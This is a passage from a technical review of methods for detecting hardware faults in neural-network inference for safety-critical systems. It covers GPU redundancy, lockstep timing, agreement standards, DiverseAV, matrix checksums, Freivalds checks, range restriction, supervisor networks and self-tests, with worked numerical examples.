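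The method relies on a function that returns the hardware thread on which a program is running. *Increased reliability on Intel GPUs via software diverse redundancy* (Andriotis, 2023) explains that the software starts exactly as many threads as the GPU can hold. Each thread looks up its position and uses it to select its work, so one half of the GPU calculates the first copy and the other half calculates the second. The GPU's scheduler still places the threads, but it no longer determines which work is done where. The result is similar to HALF.

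This is a real improvement over relying on an undocumented scheduler, and the team considers the overhead acceptable. The guarantee covers where each copy runs, so it directly addresses the problem of a broken unit. A voltage drop still reaches both halves at once, and whether it causes different errors in them depends on what each half is doing at that moment.

Since 2024, NVIDIA's CUDA software has had a feature called green contexts, which lets a program divide the SMs into separate groups and assign work to each group. This removes much of the obstacle that the Barcelona team faced with HALF, although it doesn't set the time between the copies. New hardware can also break an older method, which starts friendly kernels from separate queues. That method works only if an SM never runs work from two queues at once, and Alcaide and colleagues noted in 2019 that newer high-performance GPUs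 may enforce this less strictly. A developer who relies on it has to check it again for every new GPU and probably for every new driver.

### How much diversity is enough?

ISO 26262 calls for independent redundancy at the highest safety levels but provides no measure of how much diversity is enough. Safety experts normally judge this case by case. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that "diverse" means little more than that an assessor was satisfied, and that two assessors might disagree about the same GPU.

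Alcaide and colleagues regard the diversity provided by a time offset as sufficient because lockstep with such an offset is an established solution for ASIL D processors. That is a fair argument for a microcontroller whose hardware keeps the second core exactly two cycles behind, but it is much weaker for a GPU on which the gap starts at thousands of cycles and is unknown afterwards.

Adopting β from IEC 61508 would quantify the judgement, but its value would come from a questionnaire. Engineers can get more direct evidence by disturbing both copies at the same moment and counting how often the errors are identical, as the Vienna experiments did for power supplies, though the result holds only for the kind of disturbance they tried. They can also check the conditions for diversity while the device is running. Abella and colleagues describe two circuits for ordinary processor cores. SafeDE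 keeps a minimum distance between the two copies, and SafeDM monitors whether the cores are actually in different states. On a GPU, software could do something similar by recording where and when each block of work ran and rejecting a pair of results if matching blocks used the same SM or ran too close together in time.

Part 9 of ISO 26262 covers the analysis of dependent failures, which include common-cause faults. ISO (2018) has listed that part as due for revision since July 2024, and a revision could at least settle which evidence assessors should ask for.

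## Agreement: when two results count as the same

Even fully independent copies need a rule for deciding whether their results agree. In a lockstep processor, every output bit has to match. Loosely coupled lockstep compares only finished results. The two copies may reach these at different times and in different ways, so the designer has to decide when to compare them and how much difference to accept.

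Doran expected loosely coupled lockstep to become the norm for GPUs, because tight coupling duplicates expensive hardware. Loosely coupled lockstep, which compares finished results, also takes two executions, but as with the switchable accelerators, the hardware is free for other work when nothing needs checking. It is also more practical for device makers, who can hardly force two GPUs to work in step because the GPU manufacturer controls the schedulers, but can always compare the results. In 2022, Doran still called the results of work on this approach "inconclusive".

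Doran and Veljanovska note that if a system runs the network twice on one GPU, a permanent fault makes it unusable, whereas a system with two units may be able to continue in a reduced mode.

### When to compare

*Dependable Neural Networks Through Redundancy, A Comparison of Redundant Architectures* (Doran, Ielpo and colleagues, 2021) measured whether two similar boards finish at the same time. The team used two Jetson TX1 boards, small NVIDIA computers that combine a processor with a 256-core GPU. Each board ran an object detection network 100 times on each of 500 images, and the team timed every run. To keep other programs from interfering, they tied the test program to one processor core and gave it a high priority.

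The two boards differed in their timing profiles and in their unusually slow or fast runs. The team attributed these outliers to scheduling on the processor but could not explain why the overall profiles differed. Both boards had been used in other projects before the test. An FPGA board running a similar network also had outliers, and its times had heavier tails than a bell curve. The team tested only one FPGA unit, so this doesn't show how much the times of two units would differ. The times also include operating system work, which probably caused much of the variation.

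A checker can't rely on both results being ready at a fixed moment. Suppose two copies of a network process images from a camera that delivers one every 40 milliseconds. The first copy needs 30 milliseconds, and the second usually needs 31 but occasionally 45. A checker that reads both results 35 milliseconds after each image will sometimes find the second copy's answer to the previous image. If the scene has changed, the checker reports a fault that doesn't exist. Otherwise, the old answer may match, and the checker approves a result that the second copy hasn't calculated yet.

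If the images are numbered, the checker can hold the first result until it receives the second one with the same number. It also needs a time limit, because a copy that hangs will never deliver a result. The limit should be long enough that slow but correct runs don't raise alarms, but short enough to leave the time that the machine may need for braking. Doran and colleagues suggest synchronising the boards with a protocol such as IEEE 1588, which aligns clocks across a network. This helps both copies start together but doesn't make them finish together. The processor that passes images to the GPU and results to the checker also has to be dependable, because it could change or delay either.

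### The Zurich FPGA proposal

The same team proposed using an FPGA to avoid the timing problem. Two copies of a ready-made Xilinx accelerator would sit in separate regions of the chip, share a clock and receive the same data at the same time. A checker would compare the data they fetch and write, as in tightly coupled lockstep, and could also compare their finished results. The images could go straight to the accelerators, so the processor might not need its own safety features.

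By 2021, the team had confirmed that the standard method for isolating regions of the chip works with this design, but it was still building the circuit. It apparently never published a finished version. The publication list on ZHAW's *Prof. Hans Dermot Doran* page runs to 2026 and shows no title about one. A 2025 title on processor, co-processor and FPGA approaches still includes the phrase "work-in-progress".

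Doran and Veljanovska also still described FPGAs as their eventual target in 2024. By then they were working on a different scheme, which repeats each multiplication and compares the two products immediately, so there are no long runs to synchronise. In a Python test on a desktop computer, the first layer of the image classifier AlexNet took 302 seconds with single multiplications and 649 seconds with repeated ones. Ordinary TensorFlow took 0.05 seconds. The test shows that the principle works, but its timings are a poor guide to the speed of a hardware version, which the team expects to be much faster.

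### Why two correct runs can differ

Once both results have arrived, they may differ even though neither copy has a fault. The most common reason is the order of floating-point additions. The usual 32-bit format, called single precision, keeps 24 significant binary digits. Near 100 million, neighbouring numbers in this format are 8 apart, so adding 1 to −10⁸ gives −10⁸ again after rounding. The same three numbers can therefore have two different sums:

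(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

10⁸ + (−10⁸ + 1) = 10⁸ − 10⁸ = 0

Both calculations follow the rules of the format. In a neural network, the differences usually affect only the last few digits, but they can arise in every neuron. A GPU splits a long sum among many parallel threads, and some programs add the partial sums in whatever order the threads finish. That order can change from one run to the next, even on the same chip.

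Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list six reasons why repeated inferences may differ. They were studying how states could check each other's data centres, but most of the list applies to any neural network:

| Source of the difference | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The program uses random numbers | Record the starting value of the random number generator and reuse it |
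| The network sends each input to one of several sub-networks, and the choice depends on other inputs processed at the same time | Repeat the whole group of inputs together |
| Rounding depends on the order of additions or the number format | Use integers of a fixed size, or hardware and software that keep the order fixed |
| Sums that exceed the number range stop at its limit | Let them wrap around to the other end of the range |
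| The two systems round differently, for example after a division | Use the same rounding procedure in both |
| The hardware makes an error | Repeat calculations with large discrepancies, monitor the hardware and use ECC memory |

Adding integers avoids rounding, but a sum can still exceed the largest value the integer type can hold. If 8-bit integers stop at 127, (127 + 50) − 50 gives 127 − 50 = 77, while 127 + (50 − 50) gives 127. If they wrap around instead, 127 + 50 becomes −79, and subtracting 50 brings it back to 127, so both orders agree. But if the final sum doesn't fit, wrap-around can turn a large positive score into a negative one. Most 8-bit networks avoid both problems by using 32-bit sums, which have enough range to hold the totals.

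Baker and colleagues conclude that exactly repeatable inference is feasible. It should be easier still in an embedded classifier, which normally uses no random numbers and often processes one image at a time. If both copies run the same integer program on the same type of chip, any difference between them points to the sixth source, the hardware errors that lockstep is meant to find. The copies must also share any numerical deviations from the reference kernels. Two of Yadav's RP2040 boards would probably produce identical bits, although neither would match those kernels.

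### Three standards of agreement

The strictest standard, used in Safe-NEureka, requires the two results to be identical bit for bit. It detects every difference in the compared values, including those too small to matter, so it is unsuitable if the copies use different number formats or add numbers in an unpredictable order.

A tolerance allows for such differences. If the copies give class i the scores sᵢ and tᵢ, they agree when |sᵢ − tᵢ| ≤ δ for every class. Developers can choose δ by running both copies many times without faults, recording the largest difference and adding a margin. However, larger differences than those in the tests may occur later, and each new network needs a new δ. Checksums for floating-point calculations need a similar threshold.

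The third standard compares what the results mean, such as the class of an image or the objects found in it. *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* proposes this standard because several slightly different detections of the same object can all be correct. Designers can therefore alter the image for each copy. The copies then multiply different numbers, so a common-cause fault is less likely to produce the same error in all of them. The method is also meant to catch some of the network's own mistakes, since the detector may find a car in a shifted image that it missed in the original.

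*GPU Implementation of Semantic Diverse DMR and TMR for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* (2024) describes software that runs two or three copies of the object detector YOLOv4. The software offers 17 image alterations, including mirroring, blurring, added noise, a shift by a few pixels and a rotation of less than one degree. If an alteration moves the objects, the software has to reverse the movement before it can match the detections. It then merges the results by voting, averaging or taking the maximum, with a default confidence threshold of 0.5.

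The choice of merging method matters when one copy is faulty. In this invented example, the detector reports a pedestrian if the merged confidence is above 0.5:

| Confidence in the three copies | Voting | Averaging | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1: a fault hides a real pedestrian | reported | reported (0.53) | reported (0.8) |
| 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9: a fault creates a ghost | rejected | rejected (0.37) | reported (0.9) |

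Taking the highest score is the safest choice against missed pedestrians, but it accepts every false detection. If there are only two copies and they score a pedestrian at 0.8 and 0.1, averaging would miss the pedestrian and a vote would be tied. Merging the scores also hides the disagreement unless the device records it separately, so a permanent fault could go unnoticed for a long time.

The software can inject faults to test these combinations on two standard image collections, COCO and KITTI. It disturbs a random operation in a random layer of one copy, or the same operation in every copy. Disturbing every copy imitates a common-cause fault and is the better test of whether altering the images helps.

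### DiverseAV: two copies that see alternate images

Consecutive camera images differ slightly, so a system can get varied inputs without altering them. *Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems*, by Jha, Cui and colleagues, describes DiverseAV, a 2022 design for self-driving cars that uses this effect. It runs two copies of the driving software on the same hardware and gives them alternate images, so each copy does about half the work. An imperceptible change in a pixel's brightness, from 95 to 96 in all three colours, changes 18 of its 24 bits. In real driving data from KITTI, a median of 8 bits per pixel changed between images, while the centres of objects moved by a median of only 5 pixels.

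DiverseAV compares the throttle, brake and steering commands from the two copies. These commands differ slightly even without a fault, so the design needs a tolerance too. The team based the limits on the largest differences recorded during three long fault-free drives in a simulator, with separate limits for different speeds, accelerations and turning rates. The system averages the differences over a short window and raises an alarm if the average exceeds the limit. Averaging prevents alarms when one copy starts to brake one image earlier than the other.

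The team simulated three dangerous situations: a car ahead braking hard, a car cutting in, and a collision between two cars ahead. They injected 3,039 faults into the GPU, about half of them permanent. Only 37 of these runs ended in an accident or took the car more than two metres off its normal path. Faults in the main processor either crashed the software, which is easy to detect, or had no dangerous effect.

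The team compared DiverseAV with two alternatives. One was a loosely coupled pair in which each copy had its own processor and received every image. The other was a single copy whose commands the system checked for sudden jumps. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that came from dangerous faults, and recall is the share of dangerous faults that caused an alarm:

| Design | Precision | Recall |
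|---|---|---|
| DiverseAV | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Full duplication, loosely coupled | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| Single copy with a check for jumps | 0.17 | 0.52 |

Neither DiverseAV nor full duplication raised an alarm in fault-free test drives. DiverseAV raised its alarms well over a second before a collision, which its developers consider enough time for a backup system to take over. It increased GPU use only from 14% to 15% but doubled memory use. Full duplication also doubles memory use, and it needs twice as many processors.

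The 0.03 difference in recall is too small to show that DiverseAV detects more, since it amounts to about one of the 37 dangerous runs. The team also estimates the probability of missing a dangerous fault at 0.001, based on four missed cases in 3,189 runs. This estimate is low mainly because most injected faults were harmless. The recall of 0.87 means that about one dangerous fault in eight went undetected.

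The large difference in precision depends on what counts as a false alarm. With full duplication, more than four in five alarms came from faults that did no harm during the simulated drive. Jha and colleagues count these as false because stopping the car would not have made that drive safer. For platform integrity, they are correct alarms because the hardware had miscalculated. A permanent fault that was harmless for a minute in the simulator could also cause an accident on the next drive. DiverseAV's high precision is therefore an advantage for transient faults, but less clearly so for permanent ones.

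The design also depends on the scene changing slowly. In a sorting machine that photographs a different item each time, two consecutive images may belong to different classes, so comparing their results would not show whether the hardware had worked correctly.

### Hard cases for each standard

The two-class network from the first section shows where each standard fails. Suppose the two copies use different number formats, and the designer accepts a difference of up to 3 in each score. In the first and third rows, a fault has changed one of the first copy's weights from 5 to 4. In the second row, both copies work correctly, and their scores differ only because of rounding.

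| Case | First copy (A, B) | Second copy (A, B) | Identical bits | Tolerance of 3 | Same class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault, but the class is unchanged | 14, 11 | 16, 11 | alarm | no alarm | no alarm |
| No fault, input near the boundary | 20, 19 | 19, 20 | false alarm | no alarm | false alarm |
| The same fault on another input | 22, 23 | 24, 23 | alarm | no alarm | alarm |

Comparing classes misses the fault in the first row, as the first section showed. It also raises a false alarm in the second row, where even the smallest rounding difference can reverse the order of the scores. An object detector has the same problem near its confidence threshold, where one copy may report a pedestrian at 0.501 while the other rejects the same pedestrian at 0.499.

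The tolerance check never detects the fault on these inputs, even when the copies choose different classes. Requiring a minimum winning margin can still prevent the wrong answer. If each score may differ by at most δ between the copies, the lead of one class over another can differ by at most 2δ, so a class that leads by more than 2δ in one copy must also win in the other. With δ = 3, the device would accept a class only if its lead is greater than 6, and otherwise report "not sure". As long as at least one copy has calculated correctly, every accepted class is the one that this copy chose. However, the device would report "not sure" more often, including in all three rows of the example.

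The margin rule limits the harm from a small persistent error but doesn't reveal the fault. Averaging the signed differences between the copies over many images can reveal it. Rounding differences that are as often positive as negative mostly cancel out. If each is typically about 1 and they are independent, their average over 100 images is typically about 0.1. The faulty weight always lowers A's score, by 2 whenever the first input is 2, so the average stays near −2. In practice, consecutive images are similar, so the average would need more images to settle. Different number formats can also cause a constant offset, which the developers would have to measure before deployment.

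### False alarms and missed faults

A comparison that is almost always right can still produce far too many false alarms, because real faults are rare. A camera with 25 images per second requires 90,000 comparisons per hour. If rounding causes a mismatch in one comparison per million, the machine stops about every 11 hours. At 200 FIT per copy, the fault rate from the example on common-cause faults, a pair has a real fault about every 2.5 million hours. The check would therefore raise more than 200,000 false alarms for each real fault, and the operators would probably switch it off long before the first real fault occurred.

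Raising the tolerance reduces false alarms but also lets larger errors go undetected. Another option is to stop only after two mismatches in a row, which delays the reaction by one image and ignores errors that affect only a single image. This would cut false alarms to one in 11 million hours if false mismatches were independent, but the real improvement would be much smaller because an object close to the boundary in one image is probably still close to it in the next.

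Running the same integer program in both copies is a better solution where the hardware allows it. Correct copies then always match, so the designer can require identical bits without false alarms from rounding. The machine may still stop for a real fault that would have done no harm. To avoid stopping for every brief disturbance, Doran and Veljanovska repeat a failed operation and keep an error counter. Each mismatch adds a fixed amount to the counter, each correct operation subtracts one, and the system reports a failure only when the count reaches a limit. They set the counter so that a stream of correct operations can cancel one error, but not two in succession.

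## Checks that cost less than a second full run

Lockstep, duplicated accelerators and paired GPU runs all run the network's whole calculation twice. Checks that need less computation test a property that every correct result must have, repeat only part of the calculation, or run the hardware on an input whose answer the developers already know. Each can miss faults that a full second run would catch, but some also find faults that a second run would not.

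### Checksums for matrix multiplication

Most of a network's work consists of matrix multiplications, for which a cheap test exists. In this example, a semicolon separates the rows of each matrix:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], A × B = [19 22; 43 50]

The columns of A add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying this row of sums by B gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72. The columns of the product have the same sums, 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72, because adding the rows before multiplying gives the same result as adding them afterward. Similarly, B's row sums are 11 and 15, and multiplying A by them gives 41 and 93, the row sums of the product.

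Suppose a fault changes the 50 to 54. Column 2 then adds up to 76 instead of 72, and row 2 to 97 instead of 93. The wrong entry must be where this row and column cross, and subtracting the difference of 4 repairs it.

Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham published this method, known as algorithm-based fault tolerance, in 1984. *A Backward/Forward Recovery Approach for the Preconditioned Conjugate Gradient Method* (2015) credits them with the first such idea for matrix calculations. According to *FT-BLAS* (2021), the work needed for the checksums grows with n² for n × n matrices, while the work needed for the multiplication grows with n³. For n = 100, the multiplication takes a million multiply-accumulates, and the column check adds about 10,000 multiply-accumulates and 20,000 additions. In the 2 × 2 example, the row and column checks together need as many multiplications as the product itself,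 so the method saves work over a second full run only for larger matrices.

A device that only has to detect errors can use a single total. *Arithmetic-Intensity-Guided Fault Tolerance for Neural Network Inference on GPUs* (2021) describes multiplying each column sum of A by the matching row sum of B and adding the results. Here that gives 4 × 11 + 6 × 15 = 134, which is also the sum of the correct product's four entries. After the fault, the entries add up to 138. The mismatch shows that there is an error but not where it is, so the device has to repeat the multiplication.

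Repeating the calculation is often better than repairing its result. Row and column sums can reliably repair only one wrong entry, but the gate-level simulations by Tung and colleagues showed that a single control fault can corrupt much of a processing unit's output. Hari, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) found no evidence that the repair is sufficient for real hardware errors, so they left it out of the method they present in *Making Convolutions Resilient via Algorithm-Based Error Detection Techniques*.

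### Sums that the developer calculates in advance

In a deployed classifier the weights never change, so the developer can add them up before delivery. In the two-class network from the first section, class A has the weights (5, 2) and class B has (1, 3), so the column sums are (6, 5). For the input (2, 3), the two scores must add up to 6 × 2 + 5 × 3 = 27. The correct scores are 16 and 11, which add up to 27.

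| What happens | Scores of A and B | Their sum | Expected sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 16, 11 | 27 | 27 | passes |
| The arithmetic adds 8 to B's score | 16, 19 | 35 | 27 | alarm |
| B's first weight changes from 1 to 65 in memory | 16, 139 | 155 | 27 | alarm |
| The first input changes from 2 to 0 before use | 6, 9 | 15 | 15 | passes, wrong class |
| An addressing fault swaps the two scores | 11, 16 | 27 | 27 | passes, wrong class |
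| A's score falls by 3 and B's rises by 3 | 13, 14 | 27 | 27 | passes, wrong class |

Lockstep would miss the changed weight, but the checksum detects it because the expected sum comes from the released weights. For a layer with 100 neurons, the check takes about as much computation as one extra neuron plus 100 additions.

*Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) points out that faulty address decoding commonly swaps rows or columns in memory, and that Huang and Abraham's scheme fails to detect this. A second checksum that weights the scores differently can help. If B's score counts double, the sums of the weights are 5 + 2 × 1 = 7 and 2 + 2 × 3 = 8, so A's score plus twice B's must equal 7 × 2 + 8 × 3 = 38. The swapped scores give 43, and the scores 13 and 14 give 41, so this checksum detects both faults. The changed input still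 passes, and the device needs ECC or a separate sum over the input to detect it.

### Freivalds's random check

However many fixed checksums a developer adds, some combination of errors cancels out in all of them. In the late 1970s, the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds proposed choosing the weighting at random. To test whether C is the product of A and B, the method draws a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A × (B × r) with C × r. This takes three multiplications of a matrix by a column, or about 3n² multiply-accumulates. With the wrong product [19 22; 43 54], the four possible choices of r give:

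| r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 54) | alarm |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 97) | alarm |

If C is wrong, at least half of the possible choices of r reveal the error. Let D be the difference between C and the true product. The check passes only if D × r is zero in every row. Since C is wrong, some row of D has a non-zero entry d in a column j. Once all the other entries of r are fixed, the same row of D × r equals d × rⱼ plus a constant, which is zero for at most one value of rⱼ. At least one of the two equally likely values of rⱼ therefore makes the check fail.

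The probability of missing a wrong product is at most 1/2 per check and at most 1/2ᵏ after k independent checks. Twenty checks reduce it to less than one in a million. Drawing the entries of r from 256 values instead of two lowers the bound to 1/256 per check, so the probability that three checks all miss a wrong product is at most about one in 17 million. These bounds hold for any number and pattern of errors, provided the arithmetic is exact and the errors don't depend on r.

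A classifier that processes one image at a time benefits less from fresh random numbers. Its input is a single column, so the random weighting has to combine the layer's neurons. Combining their weights afresh would take as many multiplications as the layer itself. The developer can instead draw a few random weightings before delivery and store the resulting sums, as with the fixed checksum. The same bound applies to each hardware fault that arises independently of these weightings. But if a permanent fault cancels out under all of them for one image, the check will miss it every time that image appears, whereas fresh random numbers would probably expose it soon.

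### Convolutions and small processors

Most layers in an image classifier are convolutions, which apply the same small sets of weights, called filters, at every position in the image. Hari and colleagues at NVIDIA adapted checksums to convolutions in two ways. The simpler method adds one extra filter that is the sum of all the others, so its output at every position must equal the sum of their outputs. The other method also adds up the input values that each weight multiplies as the filter moves across the image. Multiplying these input sums by the filter sums once gives the expected total of all the layer's outputs. This method also detects many errors in the stored inputs.

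With 8-bit values, 64-bit totals were large enough to avoid overflow in the networks Hari and colleagues used, so the comparison can be exact. It must happen before the chip rescales and rounds the sums or applies the activation function, because a sum of rounded values usually differs from the rounded sum. The team suggests running these steps and pooling twice, since they make up less than 1.4% of the operations in the two ResNet classifiers it examined.

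The extra arithmetic is small, below 1% for the version with input sums, but the estimated extra running time on a Jetson AGX Xavier, an embedded NVIDIA computer, was 6% to 23%. Summing the outputs requires moving a lot of data, which takes longer than the additions. The team couldn't change NVIDIA's closed convolution routines, so they estimated the extra time by timing the added steps separately and adding the results.

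The version with an extra filter can be even slower because the routines process filters in blocks. In one layer, adding eight filters doubled the running time. Pruning, which removes filters that contribute little, can make room for the new ones. It reduced the overhead for the larger convolutions in one network from 42% to 2% or 10%, depending on the pruning method.

The team also tested both versions on GPUs in particle beams. With on-chip ECC off, the extra filter missed some corruptions, apparently because the input had changed. The version with input sums missed none, with ECC on or off. However, every input and weight in these tests was 1, so most of the correct outputs were identical. Swapping two of them would usually not have produced an error, so the beam tests provide little evidence about that weakness.

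Checksums also work on processors without an accelerator. *Low Overhead SW-based HW Fault Tolerance for tinyML and Security Applications*, by Mueller-Gritschneder, Kappes and Geier, combines them with instruction duplication, which repeats individual steps in other registers and compares the results. The slides, which include results for a 2025 conference, cover three very small networks on a simulated RISC-V processor. The combined protection reduced the share of injected faults that changed the answer from between 5% and 12% to between 0.0025% and 0.045%, and increased running time by 10% to 30%.

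The same slides quantify the argument that a better network would prevent more mistakes than checking would. For a chip with 10 gigabits of memory, they give an estimate of one wrong answer caused by bit flips in about six million inferences. The calculation uses 360 seconds per hour instead of 3,600, and the corrected figure is one in 61 million. The estimate also assumes that each flip affects only one inference, which is too optimistic for a flipped weight.

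Newer image classifiers often contain attention layers, which combine values from all parts of an image. These layers perform a matrix multiplication, a softmax and a second matrix multiplication. Because of the softmax, an ordinary checksum can't cover all three steps. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) describes a single checksum that covers them all. Adding it to an accelerator increases area by 5.3% and energy use by less than 1.9%.

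### Where rounding hides the error

With floating-point numbers, the two sides of a checksum differ slightly even on healthy hardware, so the designer has to set a threshold for the difference. The classical formula multiplies the number of products in each sum by the relative size of a rounding error, and it is valid only if the result is at most 0.01. For sums of 4,096 products, the result is 0.0005 in the usual 32-bit format. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a very short fraction, it is about 32, which is too large for the formula to be valid.

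Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, measured the differences instead. A server GPU performed 20,000 fault-free multiplications of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, which gave about 80 million row differences. From these, Khosla extrapolated a threshold that healthy hardware should exceed in only one multiplication per million. The next step was to flip single bits in finished products and count the alarms:

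| Flipped bit | Detected |
|---|---|
| Exponent | 304 of 400 |
| Sign | 156 of 200 |
| Upper four fraction bits | 10 of 200 |
| Lowest three fraction bits | 0 of 200 |

The check also caught none of 600 cases in which two or four of the lowest bits were flipped at once. Lowering the threshold would cause false alarms, because these errors are smaller than ordinary rounding differences. Mubarik and colleagues found that most classifiers tolerate errors in low fraction bits, so the missed exponent flips are more worrying. Some of those also cause small errors, since flipping the lowest exponent bit only doubles or halves a number.

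The single total works well for integers but poorly here. When Khosla added all the row sums into one number, the check missed all 1,800 samples with sign or fraction flips, because the rounding differences of thousands of rows hid the error. The analysis program also missed some of the largest errors at first, because comparing a non-finite difference with the threshold returned false, which the program counted as a pass. Any device that uses such a threshold has to test for non-finite differences separately.

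Real faults can be even harder to detect. Khosla cites tests by Ma and colleagues in which 32-bit checksums missed the corruption on 14 of 15 faulty data-centre machines, apparently because the deviations were small enough to look like rounding. An embedded classifier that uses 8-bit integers avoids this problem because its sums are exact.

Some designers ignore small errors on purpose. *ReaLM* (2025) describes a checksum for language-model accelerators with a detection rule based on how much errors disturb the model, to avoid unnecessary repeat calculations. This saves time, but it means accepting some incorrect executions.

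### Range checks and the errors that fit

A flip in a high bit often produces a value far larger than any the network normally calculates. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) introduced Ranger, a method that limits such values. Before deployment, the developer runs about a fifth of the training images through the network and records the largest activation in each layer. In use, Ranger reduces any larger value to that layer's recorded maximum, and the network continues.

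Ranger also has to apply the limits after certain later steps, such as pooling. In an example from the paper, two successive activation layers have limits of 10 and 1,000, and a fault during the pooling between them turns a 2 into 1,026. If Ranger checked only the activation layers, it would reduce this value to 1,000. Applying the first layer's limit to the pooling step as well reduces it to 10, an error that the network is much more likely to tolerate.

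In tests with six image classifiers, Ranger reduced the share of injected faults that changed the answer from 14.92% to 0.44%. It added about 0.5% more operations and did not reduce accuracy when there were no faults. Chen and colleagues left the last layer out of the tests because limiting the final scores doesn't help, and they recommend duplicating that layer. Ranger helped less with one network for steering a car, where the rate fell from 20.42% to 7.35%. That network's final step converts small deviations into large changes of angle, so errors within the limits could still do harm.

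This kind of check cannot detect an error within the normal range. If activations normally lie between 0 and 10, it misses a fault that turns 2 into 9 or 9 into 0. Zeros made up about half of the corrupted values in the simulations by Tung and colleagues. Ranger may add little protection in an 8-bit network, because clipping to the 8-bit range already limits large errors. Chen and colleagues expected their method to work in 8-bit networks too but tested only 32-bit and 16-bit numbers.

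Ranger also raises no alarm, so a permanent fault can persist unnoticed for years while Ranger corrects values. Treating every correction as an alarm would cause false alarms. In one of the networks, normal values exceeded the limits in 5 of 50,000 fault-free cases. If each case is one image, a camera taking 25 images per second would trigger a false alarm about every seven minutes.

A range check's detection rate depends on whether one counts wrong answers or the faults that can cause them. Turco, Bellarmino and colleagues (2025), in *DOC*, studied ResNet-20 with 32-bit floating-point weights and simulated 4,160 permanent faults, each of which changed one bit of a weight. Their first check adds up each layer's outputs and raises an alarm if the sum is more than six standard deviations above normal. It caught 98.53% of the wrong answers but only 17.22% of the faults that could cause one.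 A small group of faults, flips in the highest exponent bit, causes most of the wrong answers because each flip affects many images. The other dangerous faults each affect only a few images and don't change the sums enough to raise the alarm.

### Repeating only the part that matters

A device can also repeat selected parts of the calculation. *Emulated Integrity Replica* (Malik, Suvizi and colleagues, 2026) uses this method on chips that combine an accelerator in FPGA logic with an ordinary processor, which is often idle while the accelerator works. A quick program on the processor recalculates selected results and compares them with the accelerator's. If they differ, a slower program imitates the accelerator's circuit step by step from its last saved state. The system then loads the correct state back into the FPGA, and the accelerator continues.

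To decide what to recalculate, the team flipped bits in the products inside LeNet-5, a small image classifier. Faults in the convolution layers mostly had no effect on the result, so the team concentrated on the three dense layers at the end, where each neuron uses all the values from the layer before. Every misclassification they observed came from a fault in the largest 30% of the products in the first dense layer, or in roughly the largest sixth in the other two. Recalculating these products means repeating only about 5% of the network's multiply-accumulates.

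The 5% figure comes from this profile, not from a system that detected the faults while running. Another network may well show a different pattern, since flipping a given bit changes a small product by as much as a large one. Malik and colleagues warn against treating the 30% as a general value. They tested detection and recovery by altering the saved copy of the accelerator's state, not the running circuit.

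The processor is also much slower than the accelerator. The accelerator computes one dense layer with 4,096 products in 44 microseconds, while the processor can recalculate only 311 of them, or 7.6%, in that time. Checking 30% takes about 170 microseconds, so the accelerator has to wait or the check falls behind. Saving the state took 31 milliseconds, comparing it 39, working out the correct state 32 and writing it back 6. If these steps run one after another, a recovery takes about 108 milliseconds, in which almost three images arrive at 25 per second. However, the FPGA doesn't need a second accelerator, and adding one roughly doubled the logic and its power consumption in the team's comparison. The method is only for transient faults.

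Doran and Veljanovska designed a hybrid network that protects the calculations used to detect an essential feature of a critical class, such as the octagonal shape of a stop sign. Other classes, such as parking signs, may need no protection. The researchers replaced one of the 96 filters in AlexNet's first layer with a standard edge detector, whose calculations the device would repeat and compare. The detected edges go to both the rest of the network and a separate shape test. This test measures the distance from the shape's centre to its edge all the way round, which gives a curve with eight peaks for an octagon. It converts the curve into a short string of letters and compares that with a stored string. The device accepts the answer "stop sign" only if the shape is an octagon.

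The rest of the network can therefore run only once, and a fault there can't cause a round sign to be accepted as a stop sign. But a fault that makes the network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign goes undetected, because the shape test only checks stop sign results. In a car, missing a stop sign is probably more dangerous than reporting a false one. The device could also raise an alarm when it detects an octagon but the network reports something else, although other octagonal objects would then cause false alarms.

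The repeated filter is the only check on the calculation, since the shape test applies to the answer. Doran and Veljanovska have not measured how many faults the design detects. Replacing the first filter hardly affected accuracy, but the network's confidence in stop signs varied considerably with the choice of filter. Doran and Veljanovska cite earlier work that found no way to guarantee reliable execution by repeating only some layers.

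### A second network that watches the scores

*ESupNNet* (Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso, 2026) trains a small second network to recognise when the main network's scores look wrong. In an example with handwritten digits, a flipped bit made a classifier read a 5 as a 7. The score for 6 was among the highest, although a real 7 normally gives 6 the lowest score. The second network receives only the scores, scaled so that it cannot rely on unusually large values. It can therefore find errors that a range check would miss, and the main network needs no changes.

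The team tested five image classifiers by flipping bits in their weights and biases (constants that a neuron adds to its sum). The supervising networks detected between 91.5% and 95.4% of the resulting misclassifications and added only 0.3% to 1.1% more parameters. The main difficulty is the false alarm rate, which ranged from 2.6% to 12%. At 25 images per second, that is between one alarm every 1.6 seconds and three alarms per second. This is too frequent to stop the machine each time, so the team recommends reloading the parameters and running the inference again, which is practical if the reload is quick.

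The false alarm rate could be higher in normal use, because the tests used only images that the intact network classified correctly, while a real camera also delivers difficult images that produce unusual scores. The tests also covered only altered parameters, so it is unknown whether the method would detect a broken multiplier or a stuck control signal.

### Self-tests with known inputs

A self-test runs the hardware on an input whose correct output the developer has stored. It finds permanent faults that affect the test, without processing the camera's images twice. A test photograph of a dog would have exposed the accelerator that output "bird" 39 times in a row, as long as the fault lasted until the test. The test images should include several classes, because a photograph of a bird would not have exposed this fault.

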